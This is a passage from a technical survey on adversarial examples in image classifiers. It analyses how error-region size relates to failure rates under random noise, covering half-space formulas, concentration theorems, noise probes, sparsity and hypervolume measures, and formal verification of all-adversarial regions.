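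In one slice, however, the PGD error and the noise error have different labels. In the main ImageNet example, a panda, both errors have the label "miniature poodle", but an untargeted attack found the label "indri" at a distance of 0.024, about eight times closer. If the "indri" region were also a half-space, noise at σ = 0.08 would land in it 38% of the time. Ford and colleagues give a noise rate only for "miniature poodle".

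The two main examples also show how the formula does in reverse. The last column below applies it to the distance that PGD found.

| Image | σ | Measured error rate in noise | Distance the formula gives | Distance PGD found | Error rate implied by PGD's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.04 | 0.21% | 0.115 | 0.159 | 0.0035% |
| ImageNet | 0.08 | 0.1% | 0.247 | 0.189 | 0.9% |

(For the CIFAR-10 image, Ford and colleagues print a predicted distance of 0.081, which would fit an error rate of 2.1%.) PGD's distance is 39% longer than the formula's in one case and 23% shorter in the other, so the formula predicts the distance of the nearest error fairly well from a measured failure rate. It is poor at estimating the failure rate from that distance, because the implied rates are 60 times too low and 9 times too high, even at failure rates high enough to measure by simple counting.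 The nearest error is more useful as a place for a statistical estimator to concentrate its samples.

The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues is an exception to the pattern, because it resists small attacks better than an ordinary network but is less accurate under random noise. Under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. Under pepper noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4%. Ford and colleagues explain that the network seems to have learned to threshold its input, turning each pixel roughly into black or white. Thresholding removes small changes to every pixel, but the response is far from linear, and larger random changes get through.

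### Random directions and the square root of the dimension

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) compared the lengths of adversarial and random changes. If the decision boundary is flat and lies at distance d from the clean image, the distance to it in a random direction is d divided by the cosine of the angle between that direction and the shortest route. In n dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular and the cosine is typically about 1/√n, so the shortest adversarial change is about 1/√n as long as a random change that causes an error. The ratio is about 1/28 for MNIST, 1/55 for CIFAR-10 and 1/400 for the paper's ImageNet networks. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had covered the linear case.

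This is the half-space formula in another form. Dividing the typical noise length σ√n by d gives √n / |Φ⁻¹(μ)|. For CIFAR-10 at a 1% failure rate, this is 55.4/2.33, or about 24, which is also the ratio of 5.54 to 0.23.

Fawzi and colleagues also studied an attacker who may only combine k randomly chosen directions out of the n input dimensions. The shortest successful change should then be √(n/k) times as long as the unrestricted one, so an attacker confined to a random 1% of the dimensions should need a change ten times as long. They tested this on four networks, two for small images and two for ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. Even at 1% of the dimensions, the measured length was on average 4% to 10% above the prediction. A random 1% of the dimensions would almost always miss a small, round region of errors, so the errors near these images must be broad in a great many directions, which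 a single attack can't show.

The theorem behind these numbers requires a nearly flat boundary, with a radius of curvature at least 5·n/k times the distance to it. For k = n/1000, the radius must be at least 5,000 times the distance, and Fawzi and colleagues found that the curvature visible in two-dimensional slices met this requirement. Pure noise corresponds to k = 1, for which a CIFAR-10 network would need a radius of more than 15,000 times the distance. The accurate results for attacks in random subspaces don't establish that the boundary is that flat.

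In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) fixed a failure probability and scaled up random noise until the network failed that often. Their theory replaces the curvature condition with a looser requirement that the boundary near the clean image fit between two parallel planes. For VGG-19, an ImageNet network, they predicted that Gaussian noise would have to be between ½√n and 2√n times as long as the nearest adversarial change to cause errors 15% of the time. They checked this on 30,000 images, using noise that affected only nearly white pixels. Most images fell within the predicted range, though those with many white pixels could exceed the upper limit. They also correctly predicted that most images would keep their label when rounded to 3 bits per value, which visibly damages the picture.

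Estimating a distance to within a factor of two is good accuracy for a length, but whether it is good enough for estimating a probability depends on how rare failures are. Under the half-space formula, doubling or halving the distance changes a failure rate of 15% to about 2% or 30%, and a rate of one in ten million to about 10^-25 or 0.5%.

The attacker's advantage also depends on the norm and on how the network's weights are distributed. Franceschi and colleagues show that under the L-infinity norm, the √n ratio holds for a typical linear classifier but disappears for one that uses a single pixel, because uniform noise changes that pixel by nearly as much as an attack would.

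### Theorems that make nearby errors unavoidable

Another group of results concerns whether any classifier could avoid adversarial examples. These results use concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any region that fills at least half of the space. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) explains that some of them derive adversarial examples from a classifier's ordinary test errors, while others hold even for a classifier that makes no such errors. Both kinds imply that an error exists near most inputs, but neither gives the size of the error region around any particular input.

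*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies a toy problem in which a network classifies points by which of two concentric spheres they lie on. The spheres are in 500 dimensions and have radii 1 and 1.3. The paper proves that if a network misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about −Φ⁻¹(μ)/√n, where n is the number of dimensions and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

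A ReLU network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million random test points, but an attack that moved only along the spheres found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. If the errors formed a cap (the part of a sphere sliced off by a flat cut), an average distance of 0.18 would correspond to an error rate of about 3 in 100,000. The network would then have made nearly 300 errors on the ten million test points from the inner sphere, but it made none.

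A two-dimensional slice through the input space can give a misleading impression of how often a network fails. In a random slice through this problem, the network's boundary was almost perfect. In a slice through two errors that the attack had found, the network misclassified the entire outer circle. A two-dimensional slice has no volume in 500 dimensions, so this result is consistent with the network's overall error rate, which was below one in ten million.

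Gilmer and colleagues could analyze a simpler network exactly. Its boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 coefficients, and the network makes no errors only if all of them lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, more than 300 were outside that range, but for a random point the mistakes averaged out. They estimate the network's error rate as 10^-11 in one part of the paper and 10^-20 in another. With unlimited training data, the same network had every coefficient in range and no adversarial examples, so the geometry alone did not make adversarial examples unavoidable.

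Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result that covers perfect classifiers too. Images are points in a cube whose sides run from 0 to 1. Take a class that the classifier assigns to at most half of the cube, and let U be the highest density of that class, where 1 means spread evenly over the whole cube. A random image from the class is either misclassified or within L2 distance ε of an adversarial example with probability at least

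1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) takes this corrected form from the proof. If U = 1, at least 99.3% of images have an error within a distance of 1, which is short compared with the diagonal of 55 in the 3,072-dimensional cube. But the bound guarantees nothing once U exceeds 145, and U must exceed 145 for any class that occupies less than 1/145 of the cube. Under the L-infinity norm at ε = 8/255, the bound guarantees nothing even for U = 1.

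Real images occupy far less of the cube than that. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has most of its probability in a very small volume. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated concentration from samples of real datasets and concluded that concentration is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable.

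Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured this volume for photographs of seeds, photographs of food and AI-generated pictures. They drew a box around each class, aligned with the directions in which its images vary most. For the seeds at 64 × 64 pixels, the average result corresponds to a volume of about 10^-9700, where the whole cube has a volume of 1. At the high density this implies, the theorem guarantees nothing for changes shorter than about 84, three quarters of the cube's diagonal. But PGD succeeded on 90% of those images with changes no longer than about 2.9, even against the most robust network tested on them, so the theorem doesn't explain why these adversarial examples exist.

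They then trained 192 networks on the three datasets at resolutions from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400, including networks with adversarial training and other defences. For the most robust network at each resolution, they found the mean squared change per pixel value needed for a 90% attack success rate. As the resolution rose, this change fell by a factor of about 6 for food and more than 20 for the AI-generated pictures, so attacks on larger images can be fainter.

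The total L2 length of the change, however, grew by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 2.7, because the larger images have 39 times as many values. Whether higher resolution makes a network less robust therefore depends on the measure, and neither measure gives a failure probability under noise. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the fainter attacks are due to high-dimensional geometry, the way real images are distributed, or the networks themselves.

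## Probing experiments: how much surrounds a found adversarial example

Theory cannot settle how large a real network's error regions are, so researchers have measured what surrounds an adversarial example, partly to resolve a disagreement that dates from 2013. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tried to explain why a network that seldom fails on test images has an error close to almost every test image. They suggested that adversarial examples are extremely improbable but "dense (much like the rational numbers)", and said they did not understand how often such examples occur.

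You can find a rational number (a fraction) as close as you like to any number, but together the rational numbers take up no length on the number line, so a number picked at random is almost certain not to be rational. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, used this fact to define a classifier that tells positive numbers from negative ones but gets every rational number wrong. It makes no mistakes on random test numbers, yet every number has adversarial examples arbitrarily close to it.

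Tanay and Griffin object that nobody has explained why a network would learn such a strange rule, or what would create these "pockets" of error. A continuous network can't have pockets with no volume, because every error has a small ball of errors around it. But the pockets could have so little volume that random noise almost never hits one.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples don't lie in tiny pockets. They moved an MNIST image of a 4 along its FGSM direction by varying amounts ε and recorded the ten logits of a maxout network. The logits changed almost linearly with ε, and the wrong labels held over a wide range of values. Different networks also often shared errors. When a maxout network and a shallow softmax classifier both misclassified an adversarial example, they gave it the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. It would be odd for two separately trained networks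 to agree so often if their errors lay in tiny pockets. However, the experiment with the 4 tested only one line, so it can't show whether the errors fill a narrow region around that line or a whole half-space.

Tanay and Griffin reject the pocket explanation, but they also doubt that linearity and high dimension are enough to explain adversarial examples. When they enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, the changes that fooled a linear classifier on 99% of them were just as visible as before. In their account, realistic images occupy a thin sheet within the space of all images. The decision boundary separates the classes within the sheet, but it can be tilted so that, just outside the sheet, it runs close to the images. A small change in the right direction then moves an image across the boundary, while random noise seldom moves it far in that direction. Such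 a boundary can be perfectly flat, like the edges in the slices by Ford and colleagues.

### Adding noise to an adversarial image

The obvious test for pockets is to disturb the adversarial image and see whether it keeps its wrong label. Tabacof and Valle ran this test in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015) on three classifiers: logistic regression on MNIST, a convolutional network on MNIST, and OverFeat, an ImageNet network from 2013.

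The experiments used 125 adversarial images for each classifier. The MNIST set started from 125 correctly classified digits, each with a random wrong label as its target. The ImageNet set started from five images from each of five classes, and each image was attacked with five targets, such as "bolete", a type of mushroom. The attack searched for the smallest distortion that would produce the target label, so it tended to stop just past the decision boundary.

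Tabacof and Valle then added Gaussian noise to every adversarial image and to its original. The variance of the noise ranged from 2^-5 to 2^5 times the variance of the distortion, so the strongest noise had a standard deviation 5.7 times the distortion's. At each level they drew the noise 100 times per image and recorded whether the classifier gave the original label, the target label or another label.

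The adversarial images were not isolated, since on average the noise had to be considerably stronger than the adversarial distortion before the target label disappeared completely, especially on OverFeat. The original images were much more stable than the adversarial ones. But the adversarial images varied widely, with some keeping the target label even under the strongest noise and others losing it under faint noise.

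A flat boundary could explain much of the contrast between adversarial images and originals. Let D be the length of the distortion and n the number of pixel values. If we ignore any average shift, noise with the same variance as the distortion moves an image towards or away from the boundary by a random amount with standard deviation D/√n, which is D/28 on MNIST. For the strongest noise, the standard deviation is about D/5, and an original at a distance D from the boundary would cross it about four times in ten million. An image exactly on the boundary would end up on the wrong side half the time, however strong the noise.

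The same reasoning may explain another finding. On OverFeat, either nearly all the noisy copies of an adversarial image kept the wrong label or nearly all of them lost it, while on MNIST intermediate results were common. OverFeat's input has 146,523 values, so noise with the variance of the distortion moves an image only D/383 towards the boundary. If the attack had overshot a flat boundary by 1% of D, 99.99% of OverFeat's noisy copies would keep the wrong label, but only 61% of MNIST's would. If the boundary were slightly curved, nearly all of OverFeat's copies might lose it instead.

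How often an adversarial example keeps its wrong label when noise is added depends heavily on how far past the decision boundary the attack stopped. This rate doesn't measure the network's probability of failure, because a camera's noise disturbs the clean image, not one an attacker has already altered.

Because the attack's distortions contained more extreme pixel changes than Gaussian noise does, Tabacof and Valle also tested noise drawn from the distortions' pixel values. On OverFeat, this noise changed more labels than Gaussian noise of the same variance, for both adversarial and original images. On MNIST, the two types of noise had similar effects.

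### Counting adversarial directions

Noise probes measure how stable an error is, but not the shape of the region around it. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues tried to measure how many dimensions that region has. They looked for the largest set of mutually perpendicular changes to an image that each fool the network on their own.

Let g be the gradient of the loss at the clean image and ‖g‖ its length. Suppose that an error requires the loss to rise by γ. If the network is roughly linear, a change r raises the loss by the dot product of g and r, so r must have a length of at most ε and a dot product with g of at least γ. A change of length ε straight along the gradient raises the loss by ε‖g‖. The fraction of this increase that the attacker needs is

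α = γ / (ε‖g‖).

(Tramèr and colleagues print this ratio upside down.) Their lemma gives the largest possible number of perpendicular changes in a space of n dimensions:

k = 1/α², rounded down, or n if that is smaller.

The proof uses Pythagoras's theorem. If you split the gradient g into components along k perpendicular directions, the squares of the components add up to at most ‖g‖². Each component must be at least α‖g‖, so k·α² can't exceed 1. To reach this limit, you tilt the k directions until they all make the same angle with g, as the three edges that meet at a cube's corner do with the cube's diagonal from that corner.

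If the boundary is flat and lies at distance d, then α = d/ε and k is (ε/d)², rounded down. In that case the number of directions is just another way to express the distance to the nearest error. The new information comes from checking how many of the calculated changes really fool a network.

Tramèr and colleagues tried this on fully connected networks for MNIST, with changes of L2 length up to 5. That limit is large, equivalent to changing every pixel by 0.18 or turning 25 white pixels black. They found an average of 44.28 successful perpendicular changes per image, and more than 200 for the most vulnerable images. On average, 24.87 of these also fooled a second network that the calculation had not used. Random combinations of the changes, again with length 5, fooled the original network in 99% of cases and the second in 89%.

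The 99% figure is difficult to interpret, because Tramèr and colleagues say only that they sampled at random from the space that the changes span. That space contains the gradient, so if they had sampled it uniformly, half of the samples would have pointed against the gradient, and on a nearly linear network only about 16% would have raised the loss by the required γ. On such a network, every sample would have raised the loss by that much if they had added the changes with positive weights, but positive combinations make up only 2^-44 of the directions in a 44-dimensional space. So either the samples came from a narrow cone within the space, or the network was far from linear at this distance.

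Convolutional networks gave smaller numbers, with an average of 15.18 directions, of which 2.24 transferred, and success rates of 80% and 63% for the random combinations. The count also depends on the search method. In fully connected MNIST networks, a method that stayed within the region where the network is exactly linear found an average of 2.58 directions, and one based on a second-order approximation found 1.

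Even a 44-dimensional subspace of errors has no volume in a 784-dimensional space, because it has no thickness in the other 740 directions. A sheet of paper with no thickness would likewise take up no volume in a room. Uniform noise therefore has zero probability of landing exactly on the subspace. Continuity gives the errors some thickness in those 740 directions, but Tramèr and colleagues did not measure it. Even if the errors extended half as far as the allowed changes in each of those directions, they would fill only about 2^-740 of the perturbation set.

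If we assume that the boundary is flat, we can convert the count of directions, k, into a probability. A change of length ε in a random direction then crosses the boundary with a probability of about Φ(−√(n/k)). For n = 784, this is about one in 80,000 when k = 44 and 2.4% when k = 200. Both are far larger than 2^-740 only because we assumed a different shape.

The same paper also tests an Android malware classifier that uses 1,000 yes-or-no features of each program. An attack that flipped up to ten features at a time succeeded on 89% of the programs and found an average of 42 successful sets of flips that shared no features. But flipping ten random features did not raise the error rate.

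### Dimension and size

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, estimated dimension from distances instead. Local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, measures how fast the number of neighbours grows as you look farther from a point. If doubling the radius brings in eight times as many neighbours, the dimension is ln 8 / ln 2 = 3. In practice, they measured the distances r₁, r₂, …, r_k from an image to its k nearest neighbours and calculated

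LID = −1 / [average of ln(rᵢ / r_k)].

Adversarial examples usually had a higher local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) than normal or noisy images. On CIFAR-10, a detector based on LID gave adversarial examples from Carlini and Wagner's attack a higher score than other images 98.94% of the time. But each image's LID was calculated only from its distances to normal images, in batches of 100, using the activations inside the network. A high LID therefore shows where an adversarial example lies in relation to normal images, but not how far the errors around it extend.

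Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces of Adversarial Examples*, found LID ineffective for adversarial examples made on a different network and concluded that it has a limited ability to describe adversarial regions.

A more recent study looks at everything a network assigns to a class, instead of the neighbourhood of one image. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define a class region as all the images to which a network gives that class a probability above 0.9. To sample it, they start from an image of pure random noise and follow the gradient until the probability passes 0.9. They then calculate the participation ratio of the samples, which estimates how many directions they spread out in. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances of the samples along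 their main directions,

participation ratio = (sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²).

Equal variance in m directions and none in the others gives exactly m.

The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a single class. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have lower ratios, but even the most robust ones had a ratio of around 250. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that an ordinary network's "cat" region fills nearly all of image space, so a picture of anything else is bound to be close to it.

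The measurements don't support this claim about volume. Only one class at a time can have a probability above 0.9, so the ten class regions can't overlap, and on average each fills at most a tenth of the space. The participation ratio describes how evenly the samples spread, regardless of scale, so shrinking a region to a thousandth of its width leaves the ratio unchanged. In a continuous network, every class region that contains an image has 3,072 dimensions in the strict sense, however small the region is.

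The sampling method probably inflates the ratio for ordinary networks too. Random noise images already have a participation ratio of 3,072. Salvatore and colleagues found that the distance from noise to a class region fell towards zero in the networks with the highest ratios, so the samples for those networks must have been almost the same as the starting noise.

To show how dimension could cause vulnerability, Salvatore and colleagues use a toy model in which the class region is an ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D. If R is its typical radius, the expected squared distance from a random image is about

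(D − d)/6 + (√(d/6) − R)²

with the second term set to zero when R is larger than √(d/6). With D = 3,072 and radii between 6 and 30, the squared distance falls from about 500 to about 50 as d increases. But if R is close to zero, the formula gives 512 for every value of d. Even in this model, a region has to be wide as well as high-dimensional to be near everything.

The distance measurements are more informative than the dimensions. In the most robust networks, the noise images had to move a squared distance of about 600 to reach a class region, more than the average of 512 between two random images. Some of the resulting samples looked like a horse, a dog or a deer. In ordinary networks, the noise images hardly had to move, and the samples still looked like noise. This is good evidence that robust networks assign classes with high confidence less readily, but it concerns images far from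 any photograph and doesn't give the probability of failure for a photograph under noise.

### Restricting the attacker

Olivier and Raj proposed adversarial sparsity, which measures how much freedom an attacker needs instead of measuring dimension. In their L-infinity version, the attacker considers only the corners of the perturbation set, where every pixel value has moved by exactly +ε or −ε. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values, so there are 2^3072 corners.

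The algorithm first picks a corner at random and puts the values in a random order. The attacker may change only the first m values in this order, and the rest stay as they are in the corner. PGD then searches for an error, resetting the other values after each step. A binary search finds the smallest m at which PGD succeeds. Olivier and Raj repeat this with 100 random corners for each image, and the average m is the image's sparsity. Since PGD can miss errors, this average may be too high.

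For an undefended ResNet-18 at ε = 8/255, the average sparsity was 56.8, meaning that an attacker who controlled about 57 of the 3,072 values, or 1.8%, could typically fool the network with the rest set at random. An attacker needed to control 277 values, or 9%, to fool a ResNet-18 trained with PGD.

To connect sparsity with the number of adversarial corners, Olivier and Raj assume that these corners are scattered uniformly at random. An attacker with m free values can reach 2^m corners. If k of the 2^n corners are adversarial, the attacker should expect to reach one of them when 2^m · k / 2^n is about 1, which gives

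m ≈ n − log₂ k.

Under this assumption, a sparsity of 56.8 means that only about 2^-57 of the corners are adversarial, or roughly one in 10^17.

Real adversarial corners tend to be next to each other rather than scattered like this, because switching one pixel value usually changes the logits very little. Olivier and Raj mention an extreme case in which a corner is adversarial whenever one particular pixel has moved up, so half of all corners are adversarial. If the random corner is one of them, its sparsity is 0. If it isn't, the attack can't succeed until that pixel is free to change, which on average requires freeing about 1,536 values. The average sparsity is therefore about 768, far above that of the PGD-trained network, even though a random corner causes an error half the time.

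A flat boundary gives less extreme results. Here, the earlier linear model with coin-flip noise has 3,072 weights, and one unit is the effect of one pixel value. The noise then has a standard deviation of √3072, or about 55 units, and each value that the attacker controls adds one unit on average. An image with a sparsity of 277 therefore needs a shift of about 277 units, or five standard deviations. The table applies both assumptions to the average sparsities that Olivier and Raj report.

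| CIFAR-10 network | Adversarial accuracy | Sparsity | Adversarial corners if scattered uniformly | Adversarial corners if the boundary is flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 56.8 | 10^-17 | 18% |
| With spatial smoothing | 0% | 77.7 | 10^-23 | 9% |
| With JPEG compression | 0% | 80.9 | 10^-24 | 8% |
| Larger network, stronger adversarial training | 65.83% | 202 | 10^-61 | 0.01% |
| PGD-trained | 47.19% | 277 | 10^-83 | 0.00003% |

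The last two columns are not measurements. With the same sparsity, the undefended network could fail under coin-flip noise so rarely that nobody would ever observe it, or it could fail on nearly one image in five. You would have to test random corners to find out which is closer to the truth.

Olivier and Raj calculate sparsity only for images that are still vulnerable, which may explain why the network with the higher adversarial accuracy, 65.83%, also appears in the table to have more adversarial corners per image than the PGD-trained one. If a network has three vulnerable images with sparsities of 100, 200 and 600, the average is 300. If better training makes the third image completely robust, the average drops to 150, although no image has become easier to attack. Olivier and Raj suggest that this happened here, because training fixes the images with few adversarial corners first. A fair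 comparison of two networks would have to use the same images for both.

This problem doesn't affect the comparison of defences with zero adversarial accuracy, because all their images count. Among these defences, sparsity can show improvements that adversarial accuracy misses. JPEG compression and spatial smoothing, which blurs the image slightly, both increased sparsity. RICAP, which trains the network on patchworks of several images, also increased it, reaching a sparsity of 105 without adversarial training. Olivier and Raj therefore argue that some "broken" defences remove some harmful perturbations.

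The evidence is weaker under the L2 norm, where sparsity is the average angle between a random direction and the nearest successful change the attack finds. Spatial smoothing lowered sparsity from 0.180 to 0.147 radians and JPEG compression lowered it to 0.161, so any protection seems to depend on the norm.

Sparsity varies widely between images, as the stability of Tabacof and Valle's adversarial images did. On the undefended network, its standard deviation across 100 images was 52.8, nearly as large as the average. Because sparsity is measured only on changes of the maximum size, it can miss errors inside the perturbation set. For a network trained against L2 changes of length 0.5, sparsity had a local peak at that length and was lower for slightly smaller changes. Olivier and Raj think this training removed errors from the surface of the perturbation set for some images but left errors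 inside it.

### Adversarial hypervolume

Another proposed measure has a name that suggests the volume of the adversarial set, but it measures something else. Guo, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, take the probability a network gives the correct class and subtract the highest probability it gives any other class, counting negative results as zero. They run PGD at ten sizes of change, from ε/10 up to ε, and record the smallest lead it can leave the correct class at each size. The adversarial hypervolume is the area under this curve, scaled so that 1 means full confidence throughout. (The term "hypervolume" comes from the mathematics of optimizing several goals at once.)

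Each point on the curve depends on only one harmful change of that size, so a thin, needle-shaped region of errors and a half-space of errors can have the same hypervolume. The hypervolume reflects how quickly a network's confidence falls under attack, which adversarial accuracy at a single ε leaves out, but it doesn't measure how many changes cause an error.

Guo and colleagues tested three of the simple defences that Olivier and Raj had tested, also on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 but with a different network.

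| Defence | Sparsity | Adversarial hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8 | 0.0611 |
| Feature squeezing | 60.1 | 0.0394 |
| Spatial smoothing | 77.7 | 0.0105 |
| JPEG compression | 80.9 | 0.0001 |

The two measures rank the defences in opposite orders. The different networks may explain some of this, but both rankings could be right, because a defence can make a network lose confidence sooner under the worst change while also reducing the number of changes that cause an error. The figure for JPEG compression is suspiciously low. Guo and colleagues report that 3.19% of images survived the attack at the full ε, and the hypervolume could be as low as 0.0001 only if the correct class had almost no lead on any of them.

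Hypervolume can also rise while a network becomes easier to attack. When Guo and colleagues left artificially generated images out of their training data, adversarial accuracy under the L-infinity norm fell from 54.70% to 40.84%, but hypervolume rose from 0.4622 to 0.5626. They attribute this to overconfidence and recommend using both measures. Multiplying a network's logits by ten would also raise its hypervolume, even though it would leave every adversarial set unchanged.

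## Formal proof and counting: regions in which every input is adversarial

Sampling around an adversarial example can't rule out a correctly classified image among the errors. A verifier can, by proving that the margin score stays above zero throughout a region, rather than below zero as in a robustness proof. Every image in that region is then adversarial.

### Bounding a network over a box

Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, built such regions with DeepPoly, a verifier based on convex relaxation, which replaces the kinked parts of a network with straight-line limits. The verifier works on a box, a region that gives each pixel value its own lowest and highest setting. A ReLU whose input z keeps the same sign over the whole box is linear there and needs no approximation. If z can range from l (below zero) to u (above zero), the ReLU's graph has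 a kink, but it never rises above the straight line that joins its two ends:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

DeepPoly bounds ReLU(z) from below by either 0 or z, whichever leaves less area between the lower and upper bounds. It substitutes these bounds backwards through the layers until it has a linear function of the pixels that never exceeds the wrong class's lead over a rival class. The minimum of this function over the box is easy to find, because each pixel can be set to whichever end of its range lowers the function. If the minimum is above zero for every rival, the whole box is adversarial.

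Take a two-class network with two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1, and a margin score of

r = 1 − ReLU(2a + b − 1).

The ReLU's input ranges from −1 to 2, so the straight-line limit gives r ≥ 1 − ⅔(2a + b). This lower limit is −1 at a = b = 1, so the proof fails. It has to fail, because the network is wrong on only three quarters of the square and is right wherever 2a + b is above 2.

### Shrinking the box until the proof succeeds

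PARADE, the method of Dimitrov and colleagues, starts by fitting a box around the results of attacks. For pixel changes it uses 5,000 results, half of them from PGD. If the verifier can't prove that the whole box is adversarial, PARADE trims it with a linear program, which maximizes a linear quantity under linear constraints. Here the quantity is the sum of the box's widths, and the constraints require the lower limit to rise part of the way to zero. The verifier then runs on the smaller box, and the cycle repeats until a proof succeeds.

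Suppose that in the two-input example each cut must halve the shortfall, so the first must raise the lower limit from −1 to −0.5. Trimming b helps only half as much as trimming a, so the program leaves b unchanged and cuts a off at 0.625. The ReLU's input is now at most 1.25, which tightens the straight-line limit, and the new lower limit is −0.25. After two more cuts, the last of which requires a full proof, the box extends to a = 0.488, close to the largest possible value of 0.5. If the first cut had required a full proof, the box would have ended at a = 0.25.

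Dimitrov and colleagues tested this on the first 100 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10. They tried to find one region for each pair of an image and a wrong label that their attack could reach. As a baseline, they shrank the boxes by the same amount in every dimension.

| Network | Neurons | ε | Regions attempted | Proved, uniform shrinking | Proved, PARADE | Median images per PARADE region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
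| MNIST, fully connected | 1,610 | 0.045 | 53 | 41 | 53 | 10^121 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 3,604 | 0.12 | 32 | 31 | 32 | 10^494 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 48,064 | 0.05 | 29 | 15 | 28 | 10^137 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 4,852 | 0.006 | 44 | 28 | 44 | 10^486 |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 62,464 | 0.008 | 36 | 26 | 36 | 10^573 |

Computing a region for the largest network took about two minutes. That network was among the largest that such verifiers could handle well, and they could not handle ImageNet.

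Each proof covers one connected region around errors that the attack already found. It doesn't show how far the errors continue outside that region, or whether the image has other error regions that the attack missed. On the large CIFAR-10 network, the attack succeeded on 25 of the 60 correctly classified images, so no proof covers the other 35.

### A vast count and a negligible share

To turn 10^573 images into a share of the perturbation set, we need the size of that set. Dimitrov and colleagues don't spell out their counting rule, but their pictures colour each pixel by the number of values it can take, which fits the usual 256 brightness levels. At ε = 0.008, a pixel value can then move by up to two levels in either direction, so it has five options. With 3,072 values, the perturbation set contains 5^3072 images, or about 10^2147. The region's share is

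10^573 / 10^2147 = 10^-1574.

Values close to black or white have fewer options, but even with three options each, the share would be 10^-893. The same region has a share of 10^-3207 under the more common limit of 8/255, which allows 17 options per value. PARADE can also cut larger, many-sided regions out of the starting box. For this network, they typically fit inside a box of 10^654 images, so their share is at most about 10^-1493.

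The count still constrains the region's shape. A region of 10^573 images with at most five options per value must vary in at least 820 of the 3,072 values, and the network gets every combination of those variations wrong. This is much stronger evidence of breadth than the 44 perpendicular directions that Tramèr and colleagues found, because they tested only a sample of the combinations of those directions.

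PARADE's share is a valid lower bound on the failure probability under uniform noise, but a bound of this kind can be tiny even when errors are common. Suppose that all 3,072 values matter equally and that a flat boundary passes right beside the clean image, so that half of all allowed changes cause an error. Every corner of an all-adversarial box must lie on the wrong side of that boundary. The largest such box therefore keeps only half of each value's range and fills 2^-3072 of the perturbation set, or about 10^-925.

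Randomized smoothing is a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common label. In a separate experiment, Dimitrov and colleagues attacked smoothed networks with the centre of each PARADE box. The networks kept the wrong label over a radius two to six times as large as around an average individual attack result. This radius grows with the share of noisy copies that get the wrong label, so errors are denser around the centre of a box than around a typical attack result.

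### Rotations, scalings and shears

PARADE also handles geometric changes. On the small CIFAR-10 architecture, Dimitrov and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 2.5 degrees, scaling of up to 10% and a slight shear. They attempted 29 regions and proved, in an average of 23 minutes each, that every image in them was adversarial. The median region contained at least 10^599 images.

Most of those images can't be rotated, scaled or sheared copies of the photograph, because three parameters stored as 64-bit numbers have at most 2^192 combinations, or about 10^58. The count of 10^599 is larger because the verifier encloses all the transformed images in a bigger region of pixel space and proves that region adversarial. To find errors, Dimitrov and colleagues tried 15,000 random combinations of the three parameters. This search is more informative about risk than the count, because where it found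 an error, the failure probability under uniformly random transformations is unlikely to be far below 1 in 15,000 and may be much higher.

They also showed that sampling can miss parts of a region where errors are rare, which a proof would rule out. On an MNIST network, they built 24 regions in which, on average, 95.5% of sampled transformations caused an error. They then sampled the corner of each region nearest the original image, with sides a tenth as long as the region's. In 14 of the 24 corners, fewer than half of the samples caused errors, and in nine of those, none did. In a region with three parameters, such a corner is only a thousandth of the volume, so it barely affects the average.

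### Counting every unsafe input

PARADE gives a lower bound on the number of errors. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) addresses the problem of counting all the inputs in a given region that make a network break a given rule. Dividing that count by the number of inputs in the region gives what the paper calls the violation rate. If the region is an image's perturbation set and the rule is to keep the right label, this rate is the adversarial density, and therefore the failure probability under uniform noise.

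Counting a network's violating inputs is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems of counting solutions. The proof builds on the translation from 3-SAT that shows finding a single violation is NP-hard. Each solution of the 3-SAT formula corresponds to exactly one violating input, so a quick way to count violations would also count the solutions of any 3-SAT formula.

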